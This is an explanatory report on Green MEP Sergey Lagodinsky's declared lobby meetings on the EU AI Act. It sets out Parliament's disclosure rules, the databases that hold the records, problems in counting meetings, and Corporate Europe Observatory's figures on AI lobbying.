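# Sergey Lagodinsky's declared lobby meetings on the EU AI Act, 2021–23

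## What was Lagodinsky's role in the AI Act, and which meetings had to be published?

Sergey Lagodinsky is a German Green member of the European Parliament (MEP). He was one of two MEPs who negotiated the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, for Greens/EFA, the group of Greens and regionalist parties. Parliament's rules required MEPs in that position to publish the meetings they scheduled with lobbyists about the law. The published entries give a partial record of who tried to shape the text.

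The Act regulates AI according to risk. The original proposal would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set mandatory requirements for "high-risk" systems that can harm people's safety or fundamental rights (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Other systems would face transparency duties or no new obligations.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published the proposal on 21 April 2021. In Parliament, the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees led the work jointly. Each had a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's position and leads the negotiation on it. The two rapporteurs presented their first version, *Draft report* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022), on 20 April 2022. The committee amendments are dated 13 June 2022 in *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page on Parltrack, which compiles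 Parliament's records by member and by law. MEPs had tabled more than 3,000 amendments, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It then negotiated with the Commission and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, in closed talks called trilogues, which ran from that month to December 2023. Parliament held its final vote on 13 March 2024.

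### Lagodinsky's place in the negotiation

A shadow rapporteur follows a proposed law for a political group other than the rapporteur's. EU Reporter's *Key MEPs to declare meetings with lobbyists* describes the job as suggesting amendments that reflect the group's position and looking for a compromise before the votes in committee and plenary. Greens/EFA had two shadows on the AI Act. Its statement on the final vote lists Lagodinsky for LIBE and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, for IMCO (Greens/EFA, 2024). A lobbyist could reach the group through either of them, so Lagodinsky's meetings are only part of the group's contacts on the law.

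Lagodinsky was a substitute in LIBE, which did not affect his duty to publish meetings because that duty came with the role of shadow. He held a more senior post in the legal affairs committee (JURI), where he was vice-chair and also shadow on the committee's opinion on the Act. The German conservative Axel Voss drafted the opinion, which advised the lead committees. *Stellungnahme des Rechtsausschusses* (Voss, 2022) set out JURI's amendments on 12 September 2022. Neither JURI post clearly added to what Lagodinsky had to publish. The rule covered committee chairs but did not mention vice-chairs, and it applied "for each report", so it is doubtful whether an opinion counted.

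Parliament only encouraged Lagodinsky to publish his lobby meetings before he became shadow rapporteur in LIBE, so the date he took that role matters. The date is uncertain, though Parliament's papers narrow it down. An early briefing by its research service, *Artificial intelligence act*, provisionally lists IMCO as the only responsible committee, and Van Sparrentak as the only Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur. The committees then argued over which should lead, and Parliament settled the dispute in early December 2021, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021).

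IMCO and LIBE held their first joint meeting on 25 January 2022. The minutes list the two rapporteurs first among the speakers and Lagodinsky directly after Van Sparrentak, in the same part of the list as most of the IMCO shadows from the early briefing (European Parliament, 2022). That would be an odd place for an ordinary substitute, so he most likely became a shadow rapporteur between early December 2021 and that meeting, although LIBE members may have divided up the work informally before then. The next day he spoke for the Greens in JURI's debate on its opinion (European Parliament, 2022). In practice, the duty to publish covered his meetings from late January 2022 onwards, but not those from the first months after the proposal.

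After the final vote on the AI Act, Lagodinsky credited his group's efforts with bans on emotion surveillance of students and employees, some predictive policing and some categorisation of citizens. He also pointed to new environmental obligations and to the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain organisations must carry out when they deploy AI. He was less satisfied with the protections on facial recognition, which he said "could have been more robust".

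Parliament's negotiators conceded a lot on that last point. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have banned biometric identification both in real time and afterwards from recordings, except that a judge could authorise its use on recordings in a case of severe crime. The Commission had proposed to restrict only real-time use. Parliament had also asked for broader bans on emotion recognition and predictive policing than the ones Lagodinsky described nine months later.

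The statement is better evidence of Lagodinsky's priorities than of his influence, because politicians use press releases on the day of a vote to claim credit, and 499 MEPs had backed several of these demands. It also suggests that Lagodinsky and Van Sparrentak divided the work, since he spoke about surveillance, policing and migration, while Van Sparrentak spoke about the largest AI models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and an "unprecedented Big Tech lobby" against the rules for them.

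Parltrack lists about 600 amendments to the AI Act under Lagodinsky's name, against 25 for the Czech MEP Dita Charanzová. Most of the 600 were joint amendments from the group, and Parltrack counts a joint amendment once for every MEP who signed it. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much Lagodinsky drafted personally, and adding it to Van Sparrentak's would count their shared amendments twice.

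### The disclosure rule of 2019

Parliament voted on 31 January 2019 to add the publication of lobby meetings to its Rules of Procedure. Agence Europe's *MEPs will have to make their meetings with lobbyists known* (2018) had reported that the change would apply from February 2019 if the plenary approved it. The rule was about two years old when the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it covered meetings on the law from the start.

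In the May 2023 edition of the rules (European Parliament, 2023), Rule 11(3) encourages all members to publish their scheduled meetings with interest representatives online (they "should") and requires rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs to do so "for each report" (they "shall"). Parliament wrote in its summary of the 2019 decision that members in general "will have to" publish, but the rule itself does not support that reading. Transparency International EU (2022), the Brussels office of the anti-corruption organisation, also treated publication as voluntary for MEPs without an official legislative role.

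For an MEP who was shadow on the AI Act, a meeting had to meet three further conditions before the duty applied:

1. The MEP had scheduled it. Rule 11 has no definition of the word, but in ordinary usage it leaves out a chance conversation in a corridor or at a reception.
2. The other party was an interest representative, the EU's term for anyone who tries to influence its policy, whether a company, a trade body, a consultancy or a civil-society group. The test was whether they fell within the scope of the agreement behind the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of such organisations. Actual registration was a separate matter, and the rules merely advised MEPs to meet only registered lobbyists.
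3. It concerned the report. A shadow's meetings on unrelated subjects stayed voluntary.

The rule applied to MEPs, but Transparency International EU pointed out that no rule covered parliamentary assistants or the policy advisers of political groups. If a company discussed the AI Act only with Lagodinsky's assistant, or with the Greens/EFA adviser on the file, nobody had to publish the meeting.

Parliament gave members generous deadlines for publishing their meetings. Transparency International EU's *Explanatory on methodology and disclaimer* reproduces these deadlines from Parliament's guidance to members. MEPs had to publish meetings held before the committee vote by the time of that vote, and later meetings before the plenary vote. If a meeting took place too close to a vote to be published in time, the MEP had until the end of the following week.

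This allowed long delays in publishing meetings on the AI Act. The committees tabled their joint report on 22 May 2023, according to Parliament's legislative database (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). A shadow rapporteur who met a company in February 2022 could therefore wait more than a year to publish the meeting and still comply, by which time the committees had nearly finished negotiating their text. The guidance also fits trilogues badly. They began after Parliament had adopted its position in plenary, so the next plenary vote on the law was the final one in March 2024, three months after the negotiators had agreed on the text. Read literally, the guidance made that vote the deadline for publishing a meeting held during the trilogues.

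### The extension of November 2023

After allegations of corruption among its members, Parliament voted on 13 September 2023, by 505 to 93 with 52 abstentions, to extend the duty to publish meetings to all MEPs, including those with no official role on a law. The new rules took effect on 1 November 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability* (2023). They came too late for the trilogue meetings of June to October but applied during the last weeks of negotiation, up to the deal in December.

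The change affected Lagodinsky less than most of his colleagues, because he already had to publish meetings as a shadow rapporteur, but it did widen his duty. Article 7 of the code of conduct, as the European Parliament (2023) applied it from November, covers all scheduled meetings on "parliamentary business", so a meeting no longer has to relate to a particular report. It also covers meetings that an assistant attends on the MEP's behalf and meetings with officials of countries outside the EU. It does not mention the political groups' advisers.

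Under the article's exceptions, MEPs must not publish a meeting if doing so would endanger someone's life, physical integrity or liberty, and they may withhold one for other compelling reasons. In both cases they must declare it to Parliament's President instead. Penalties for breaches also became heavier, and those in the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure* (2023) include losing the daily subsistence allowance for two to sixty days.

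Since November 2023 rapporteurs have also had to annex to their reports a list of the people and organisations that gave them input. This duty came too late for the AI Act report, which the committees had tabled in May, and it does not extend to shadow rapporteurs.

The table applies these rules to Lagodinsky's meetings on the AI Act.

| Period | Stage of the law | Status of a scheduled lobby meeting | Latest time to publish |
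|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to about January 2022 | Proposal, dispute over the lead committee | Voluntary | None |
| About January 2022 to May 2023 | Draft report, amendments, committee compromises | Mandatory for shadows | Before the committee vote |
| May to June 2023 | Between the committee and plenary votes | Mandatory for shadows | Before the plenary vote |
| June to October 2023 | First trilogues | Mandatory for shadows | Unclear; on a literal reading, before the vote of March 2024 |
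| November 2023 to March 2024 | Last trilogues, final vote | Mandatory for all MEPs | No date in Article 7 itself |

### The Greens/EFA Lobby Calendar

Lagodinsky's group, Greens/EFA, had promised more than Parliament required, and had done so earlier. On 1 December 2015, its *Transparency of Meetings with Lobbyists* (2015) announced that the group was the first in Parliament to publish its members' lobby meetings automatically. Felix Reda, then a Pirate Party MEP, initiated the software, which the group developed with Transparency International.

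The tool, LobbyCalendar, works from the MEP's ordinary electronic diary. Greens/EFA (2015) explained in its press briefing that the user invites LobbyCalendar to a meeting as a "virtual attendee". The software then collects the entry and publishes it online the day after the meeting. Each entry gives the date, organisation and topic. According to AALEP's *Transparency of Meetings with Lobbyists in the EP*, the group also tries to add the lobbyists' names and a link to the organisation's page in the Transparency Register.

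In principle, this practice closes two gaps in the 2019 rule. The group publishes meetings the next day, so outsiders can see them while the negotiation is still going on. It also says that it publishes meetings with stakeholders whether or not they relate to a particular report. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament moves forward on transparency of decision making* repeats this commitment. Lagodinsky's meetings from 2021, before he became shadow rapporteur, should therefore be in the group's calendar even though Parliament did not require him to publish them.

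The group's members deliberately leave out meetings with journalists, whistleblowers or political dissidents in danger, and they do not necessarily list the lobbyists who approach them at public events and conferences. Some assistants and group advisers declare their own meetings, although neither the 2019 rule nor the group's policy requires them to.

Publication is also only partly automatic. The software publishes a meeting only after someone in the MEP's office has remembered to add the virtual attendee. If nobody does, the meeting stays in a private diary, and readers of the calendar cannot tell that it took place.

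## Whom did Lagodinsky declare meeting on the AI Act?

We could not determine how many meetings Lagodinsky declared on the AI Act, when they took place or whom he met. We could not access his individual entries in any of the four places most likely to hold them: his past-meetings page on Parliament's website, the Act's file in the Legislative Observatory (Parliament's database of legislative procedures), the Integrity Watch database and the Greens/EFA Lobby Calendar. We also did not check organisations' own disclosures or search the press fully. These gaps do not suggest that Lagodinsky met few lobbyists or failed to publish his meetings.

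Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, documented at least 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests on the Act, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. That total covers all MEPs and does not show which companies met Lagodinsky. Van Sparrentak's list does not show this either, because each MEP declares meetings separately.

### Where the entries should be

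Parliament's website is the original source for declared meetings. MEPs publish them on their individual pages, and a search tool covers all MEPs. According to *Methodology & caveats* on MP of the Week, a site that ranks MEPs by their disclosures, each record exported from the tool has the MEP's name, the date, the capacity in which the MEP held the meeting, the subject and the organisation. It also has a Transparency Register number if the organisation is registered, and the code of a legislative procedure if the MEP supplied one.

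Searching for the AI Act's procedure code, 2021/0106(COD), is the quickest way to find meetings on the law, but it misses any entry where the MEP's office typed "AI Act" as the subject and left out the code. *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, by Schmoland, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov and colleagues at Transparency International EU, urges MEPs to link meetings to procedures wherever possible, partly to limit "meaningless descriptions".

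Parliament also changed the format of its meeting data in March 2022, about two months after Lagodinsky probably became shadow rapporteur in LIBE. MP of the Week warns that the change affects older data but does not explain how, since the site covers only meetings from July 2024. Anyone counting Lagodinsky's meetings should check entries from before the change by hand. MEPs can also add, edit or remove entries later, so a count should include the date it was made.

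Integrity Watch EU, run by Transparency International EU, is easier to search. Its *Parliament meetings* data goes back to July 2019, with a separate list for the 2019–24 term, and includes a column for the committee, which Parliament's export lacks. The data comes from the MEPs' own pages, so finding the same meeting in both places does not confirm that it happened. Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe* dataset is another copy of published MEP meetings, from 2019 onwards. It may preserve entries that an MEP's office later changed, depending on when the researchers collected the data.

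The group's Lobby Calendar may be less useful for 2021 than its stated policy suggests. In *From 1 January 2020 all meetings with lobbyists can be found centrally*, the German Green Sven Giegold directed readers to Parliament's register for his meetings from that date. If Lagodinsky's office made the same switch, his voluntary entries from 2021 would be on Parliament's website and perhaps nowhere else.

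That would also mean less detail. In Giegold's older list, the entry for a meeting on 27 November 2019 with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, includes the lobbyist's name and shows that Giegold's staff held the meeting. Parliament's export has no field for individual lobbyists, and it lists staff meetings under the capacity "other".

LobbyFacts, a database run by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, does not list meetings with MEPs. It combines the Transparency Register with the European Commission's published meetings. Its coverage widened in January 2025, but only to more Commission officials.

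It is still useful for looking up an organisation whose name is already known. LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation*, for instance, gives lobbying costs of €7–8 million for the year to June 2024 and 15 lobbyists, equivalent to 6.7 full-time staff. It also lists a meeting on the AI Act on 2 March 2023 with an official from the office of Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission vice-president. LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)*, which profiles a network of privacy and civil rights groups, gives costs of €300,000–400,000 for 2020 and six lobbyists. Neither profile is evidence of a meeting with Lagodinsky.

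Recent spending figures for companies and non-commercial organisations are not comparable, because since September 2021 non-commercial organisations have had to declare their total annual budget, while companies declare what they spend on lobbying. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), organisations also write their own entries in the register, registration is voluntary and sanctions are weak.

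### What an entry contains

An entry by Axel Voss, who drafted JURI's opinion on the Act, illustrates what these declarations contain. He met SME Europe, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, on 7 September 2022. Transparency International EU's *SME Europe meetings* (2025) lists the subject as "AI Act", the committee as LIBE and Voss's role as shadow rapporteur. The entry does not record what SME Europe asked for or how Voss responded.

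The same list has three earlier meetings between Voss and SME Europe on artificial intelligence:

| Date | Subject | Committee and role | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2020 | Artificial Intelligence | JURI, member | Center for Data Innovation (a think tank), SME Europe, CLAIRE Brussels Office (an AI research network) |
| 24 June 2021 | Artificial Intelligence | General, member | SME Europe |
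| 14 December 2021 | AI in the Health Sector | General, member | SME Europe |
| 7 September 2022 | AI Act | LIBE, shadow rapporteur | SME Europe |

### How to count the meetings

Only one of Voss's four entries mentions the AI Act. Two others date from after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and may have concerned it. The fourth meeting was in 2020, a year before the proposal. That makes one confirmed meeting on the Act and two possible ones. Lagodinsky's confirmed and possible meetings should also be counted separately, because a single total would either leave out relevant meetings or include unrelated ones.

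Vague meeting subjects are especially hard to interpret in Lagodinsky's case because he worked on so many other AI files. According to Parltrack's *Sergey LAGODINSKY*, he was a substitute on Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence until March 2022, so a 2021 entry labelled only "artificial intelligence" could concern that committee's work. He was also a shadow rapporteur on the revision of the EU's product liability rules. A later meeting on "AI liability" might concern that revision or the AI Liability Directive, a separate September 2022 proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI, so it should not count as an AI Act meeting without further evidence.

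A meeting labelled "AI Act" needs a date to show whether it concerned the original law. Lagodinsky drafted JURI's opinion on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to amend the Act, and the European Parliament's *Sergey LAGODINSKY* dates that opinion to 26 February 2026. Meetings about those amendments could easily carry the same label. A count for the original law should stop at the final vote in March 2024.

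A search for Lagodinsky's meetings should cover every committee and capacity. Voss filed his meeting under LIBE, although his JURI opinion came out five days later, so a search of only JURI's entries would miss it. Lagodinsky's office could likewise have filed a meeting under LIBE, JURI or his role as a member. The subject may not be in English. Transparency International EU lists entries in German and Swedish, so the search should include "KI", the German abbreviation for AI.

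The number of meetings also differs from the number of organisations. Voss's table has four meetings but three organisations, because SME Europe is listed at all four and the other two at one each. Counting each organisation at each meeting gives six contacts. A comparison between MEPs can use any of these figures, but it has to use the same one throughout.

Inconsistent names make it harder to count organisations. The Commission's records call SME Europe "Small and Medium Entrepreneurs of Europe", and a computer would treat the two names as different bodies. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear*, notes that his own employer, Transparency International EU, can also appear as "Transparency EU" or "TI Europe". Only just over half of MEPs consistently use the official name from the register.

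A low count of meetings with companies would not show that they had little access, because large companies also lobby through trade bodies and consultancies. LobbyFacts lists Microsoft as a member of the trade bodies DigitalEurope and BusinessEurope, among many others. In the year to June 2024, Microsoft also paid the consultancy Burson Cohn & Wolfe €600,000–699,999. A meeting with any of these organisations belongs under trade bodies or consultancies, not under companies as a meeting with Microsoft.

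### Comparing lobbyists' demands with Lagodinsky's amendments

Without a named meeting, there is no sound basis for choosing a company or civil-society group whose demands could be compared with Lagodinsky's amendments. Even if the entries become available, a match between an organisation's demands and his amendments would be weak evidence of influence, since the organisation may have asked to meet him because he already agreed with it. He had worked on AI rules before the Commission proposed the Act. Parltrack lists 219 amendments under his name to Parliament's 2020 report on AI ethics and 110 to its report on civil liability for AI.

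The group's joint amendments make it even harder to trace an idea to one meeting, because a lobbyist could have persuaded Van Sparrentak or another signatory first. Distinctive wording would be better evidence, especially if it appeared in an organisation's paper before the meeting and in an amendment soon afterwards, but in none of the Greens' earlier texts. Such a match would suggest where the wording came from, though Lagodinsky might have wanted the same rule anyway.

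## How complete is the record, and how does it compare with other negotiators'?

Even a full list of Lagodinsky's declared meetings would leave out much of the lobbying on the AI Act. The 2019 rule covered only scheduled meetings, so shadow rapporteurs did not have to publish unplanned conversations, emails or position papers.

Companies also lobbied in writing. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which draws on documents the Swedish government released under freedom of information rules, reports that Google and Microsoft sent several position papers to member states during the trilogues. Meta sent them a 134-page table that set its own wording beside the texts of the Commission, Parliament and the Council. If Parliament's negotiators received similar papers, their lists of meetings would not show it.

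Events are another gap in the record. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), an earlier report for the same group, describes a summit that the news outlet Politico held in April 2022. A Google vice-president argued there that general-purpose AI models, which have many uses, should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Google sponsored the event, and Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, and Axel Voss took part. An MEP could hear a company's case this way without holding a meeting that clearly had to be published.

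Lobbyists also had good reason to approach staff, whose meetings the rule did not cover until November 2023. One parliamentary assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists find it "more productive to meet with the assistant", because assistants and political advisers do the drafting.

The entries also do not record what anyone said. Van Sparrentak described some of her meetings to Corporate Europe Observatory. OpenAI gave her a presentation on ChatGPT, assured her it was doing all it could on safety and asked for "flexibility". Members of Microsoft's ethics team argued for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. The observatory found little comparable information about other MEPs' meetings.

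### Why outsiders could not check compliance

To find a missing entry, an outsider needs another record of the meeting, and Parliament does not supply one. In response to a request about another MEP's meetings, published as AsktheEU's *Meetings of MEP Alexander Bernhuber with FACE, Verein Almweideschutz, and Bayer AG*, Parliament's administration said that it had no access to members' private offices. The Commission releases minutes, which sometimes indirectly reveal contacts with Parliament. In one set that Schyns quotes, Facebook mentioned being in touch with MEPs about the AI Act, but the quoted passage does not include their names.

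There was also no central list of the MEPs who had to publish. Kergueno (2020) considered compliance almost impossible to monitor for that reason in *MEPs have published over 8,000 lobby meetings*. Committee chairs were easier to check because their names are well known, and only 16 of the 22 had published meetings linked to a report. The other six may have met no lobbyists on their committees' reports, left meetings out, or still been waiting for a vote after which they had to publish.

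Parliament's late deadlines caused the same difficulty with the AI Act. Schyns found that some MEPs who had to publish their meetings did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, the shadow rapporteurs for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, had reported no meetings even then. But Schyns was writing in February 2023, three months before the committee vote, when publication became due. The passage does not name the late reporters, so it does not show whether Lagodinsky was one of them.

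An MEP who broke the rule ran little risk of a penalty. Pearson (2022), in *Transparency International EU finds patchy publication of lobby meetings among MEPs*, quotes the organisation's policy officer Vitor Teixeira as saying "there is no oversight or enforcement of the rules". The organisation called on Parliament to start sanctioning breaches. In his summary, *TI Study*, the Green MEP Daniel Freund also describes the rule as unenforced.

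### Voss's missing entries

Published entries can also disappear. In a letter of 28 June 2023 to Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola, Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) and three other groups raised concerns about Voss's outside jobs. He sat on Deutsche Telekom's data protection advisory board, for which he declared €500–1,000 a month. He had reported two online meetings with the company about data strategy, on 30 August and 29 November 2021, but both had since disappeared from his list on Parliament's website.

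The letter's source for the two meetings is a saved copy of the list from 15 February 2023. The entries were still there eleven months after Parliament changed its data format in March 2022, so that change cannot explain their loss.

Another of Voss's entries changed after journalists asked about it. He had declared a meeting in Berlin about a different law with B-Connect, a PR company affiliated with a law firm that paid him as a freelancer. The entry later described the meeting as a phone call.

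Voss did not respond when the groups contacted him, as they repeated in Corporate Europe Observatory's *NGOs condemn MEP’s side activities in complaint on conflict-of-interest risk* (2023). They did not allege that he had acted in Parliament to benefit his outside employers, but they asked Metsola to find out why the two meetings were no longer listed. The meetings may have been removed for an innocent reason, such as to correct a mistaken entry. The letter connects them with Voss's earlier report for the special committee on AI, not with the AI Act.

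The case shows that an MEP's list today may differ from the one readers saw in 2023. That applies to Lagodinsky's list too, although the letter contains no complaint about him.

### How many MEPs published meetings

Before November 2023, most MEPs could choose whether to publish their lobby meetings, and many published none. Transparency International EU measured this by collecting the meetings listed on MEPs' pages on Parliament's website. The Spanish newsroom Civio did the same for *Half of all MEPs do not disclose any meeting with lobbies* on 28 April 2021, a week after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

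| Count | MEPs with at least one published meeting | Greens/EFA members with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 (Kergueno) | 259 of 704 (37%) | 91% |
| April 2021 (Civio) | 359 of 705 (51%) | 70 of 73 (96%) |
| June 2025 (Schmoland and colleagues) | All but 88 (about 88%) | 100% |

Identity and Democracy was at the other extreme, with 8% of its members publishing in 2020 and nine of 74 in 2021.

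*The Elephant in the Room* (Teixeira, Hinds and Pearson, 2022) compares how many meetings MEPs published, using 28,344 entries for July 2019 to June 2022. Among members who published meetings, Greens/EFA had the highest average, at 111.8 per MEP, followed by the liberal Renew group (60.8), the Socialists and Democrats (50), the Left (33.2) and the centre-right European People's Party, or EPP (27.2). Identity and Democracy had the lowest, at 2.5.

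Pearson's press summary describes the 111.8 as an annual figure, but the chart in the full brief gives it as the average for all three years. The chart is right, because an average of 111.8 a year would mean about 335 meetings over three years, and the brief's ranking of individual MEPs shows that only three Greens published that many. The correct annual average is about 37.

Lagodinsky does not appear in the same ranking, whose fifteenth and last MEP had published 271 meetings. He had therefore published at most 271 meetings for those three years, across all subjects, when the researchers collected their data in September 2022.

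The differences between these averages reflect disclosure more than lobbying. Lobbyists are unlikely to have met a typical Green 45 times as often as a typical member of Identity and Democracy. Greens/EFA had its Lobby Calendar, and its members were used to publishing voluntarily. Teixeira and colleagues also warn that MEPs near the top of their ranking may still omit meetings, while others much lower down may publish all of theirs. A long list of AI Act meetings for Lagodinsky could reflect his group's habits, and a short list for another shadow rapporteur would not show that the MEP met few lobbyists.

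### Corporate Europe Observatory's counts

The 565 meetings with business interests that PYMNTS reported were not all about the AI Act. The figure comes from Schyns, who used Parltrack's data on 35,287 lobby meetings, collected from Parliament on 16 January 2023. Schyns included a meeting if its title or "related" field mentioned artificial intelligence in any language, or if the entry mentioned the special committee on AI. The observatory then used public information to classify the lobbyists.

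| Type of lobbyist | Meetings on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 391 | 39% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17% |
| Public bodies and governments | 154 | 15% |
| Civil society | 130 | 13% |
| Academia and think tanks | 127 | 13% |
| Unclassified | 36 | 4% |
| Total | 1,012 | |

The first two rows add up to 565 meetings. Some of those could not have concerned the Act, so 565 is not a safe minimum. Voss's April 2020 entry in Transparency International EU's list, for example, fits the search rule but predates the proposal by a year. The total also leaves out every meeting that an MEP did not publish.

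The 66% figure has the same flaw. A Corporate Europe Observatory press release presents it as the corporate share of MEPs' meetings on the AI Act in 2023, but the underlying report counts meetings on AI in general. According to the report, MEPs had registered 277 such meetings for 2023 by 12 October, and 185 of them (just under 67%, up from 56% in 2019–22) were with industry and trade associations. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about a tenth.

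March 2023 was the busiest month, with 67 meetings, as the rapporteurs proposed obligations for general-purpose AI. OpenAI had seven meetings with MEPs in 2023, four of them in March.

Only 52 of the 277 meetings took place after Parliament's vote in June 2023. That number may be low partly because some meetings were published late, as the deadline for publishing trilogue meetings was unclear. The count also stopped two months before the final deal.

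In Schyns's data, the EPP and Renew accounted for 61% of the meetings with industry, while the Greens and the Left accounted for nearly half of those with civil society. Because the Greens publish many more of their meetings than the EPP, the data probably make civil society's access look better than it was, and the true corporate share may have been higher than 56%.

Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, not a neutral source, and it demanded less access for Big Tech in its press release on the 66% figure. It may also have written the loose description of the 565 meetings, since the PYMNTS text refers to "our new report". The counts are more trustworthy than the headlines because the observatory explained its search rule and published the data.

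### Lagodinsky and the other negotiators

The observatory's two reports do not compare the negotiators' totals in their main text, so there is no reliable figure for Lagodinsky's AI Act meetings in 2021–23 to compare with those of co-rapporteurs Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache or the other shadow rapporteurs.

The evidence on individual negotiators is too thin to show who met lobbyists most often. Lacapelle and Madison had reported no meetings by early 2023. Voss had declared the AI Act meeting with SME Europe, and Corporate Europe Observatory adds that he reported meetings on AI with ETNO, GSMA and Bitkom, three industry bodies to which Deutsche Telekom belongs. Van Sparrentak met OpenAI and Microsoft.

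The figures for political groups give a rough idea of what to expect from a Green MEP. The Greens and the Left together reported nearly half of the 130 civil-society meetings in Schyns's data, or roughly 60. They reported 13% of the industry meetings, or about 51 if "industry" excludes trade associations. On that reading, the two groups met civil society somewhat more often than they met individual companies.

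Lagodinsky's own balance of meetings could easily have differed from his group's, because the group figures combine dozens of MEPs, most of whom did not negotiate the AI Act. Companies also had more reason to seek out the two Green shadow rapporteurs than the rest of the group.

Parltrack's collections would allow a fairer comparison, because they recorded every MEP's list on the same two dates, in January and October 2023. They would also show whether Lagodinsky added meetings late or removed any between those dates. Even then, Benifei and Tudorache should have longer lists than a shadow rapporteur who disclosed just as fully, because they led the negotiation and lobbyists had most to gain from meeting them.

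### Disclosure since 2024

Schmoland and colleagues counted over 30,000 declared meetings in the first year of the Parliament elected in 2024, 314% more than in a similar period of the previous term. They attribute most of the rise to the new rule that all MEPs must declare their meetings. Fourteen of the 20 organisations with the most meetings represented commercial interests. Every Greens/EFA member had declared at least one meeting by June 2025, so Lagodinsky must have done so too.

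Compliance remained uneven. Schmoland and colleagues find it more plausible that the 88 MEPs with no entries failed to declare their meetings than that they held none. Nearly 40% of the members in the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group or in no group had published nothing. Among the most common subjects, MEPs listed "exchange of views" and "exchange" without specifying what was discussed. They still did not have to declare informal meetings, and the researchers considered penalties such as reprimands too weak.

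Details in an entry can be doubtful too. Kroet (2025) reported 66 meetings between MEPs and Amazon in a year in *EU Parliament ban doesn’t impact Amazon’s meetings with lawmakers*. MEPs had listed 19 of them as held in Parliament, although the company's lobbyists had lost their access badges. Kroet suggested that some of these meetings may have been online or with consultants, while Parliament pointed out that Amazon's representatives could still apply for visitor badges.

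MP of the Week reports that MEPs had published 65,238 meetings for the current term by 8 June 2026, and that no oversight body actively polices the declarations. The site also scores shadow rapporteurs on whether they have declared any meeting on each law they follow. Its *Brando Benifei* shows at least one meeting for five of his six laws, and its *Axel Voss* (2026) for two of his four. A low score does not prove a breach, because the site misses entries without a procedure code and an MEP may have met no lobbyists on a law. The scores also cannot supply what is missing for 2021–23.

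Lagodinsky's duty to publish meetings was clearer when he drafted JURI's 2026 opinion on amending the AI Act, because the current rule is not limited to reports. It is not established whether he published any meetings for that opinion. His European Parliament profile does not show this, because members' meetings are on a separate page. The opinion itself may also list the people and organisations that gave him input, if Parliament treats opinions as covered by the duty to annex such a list.
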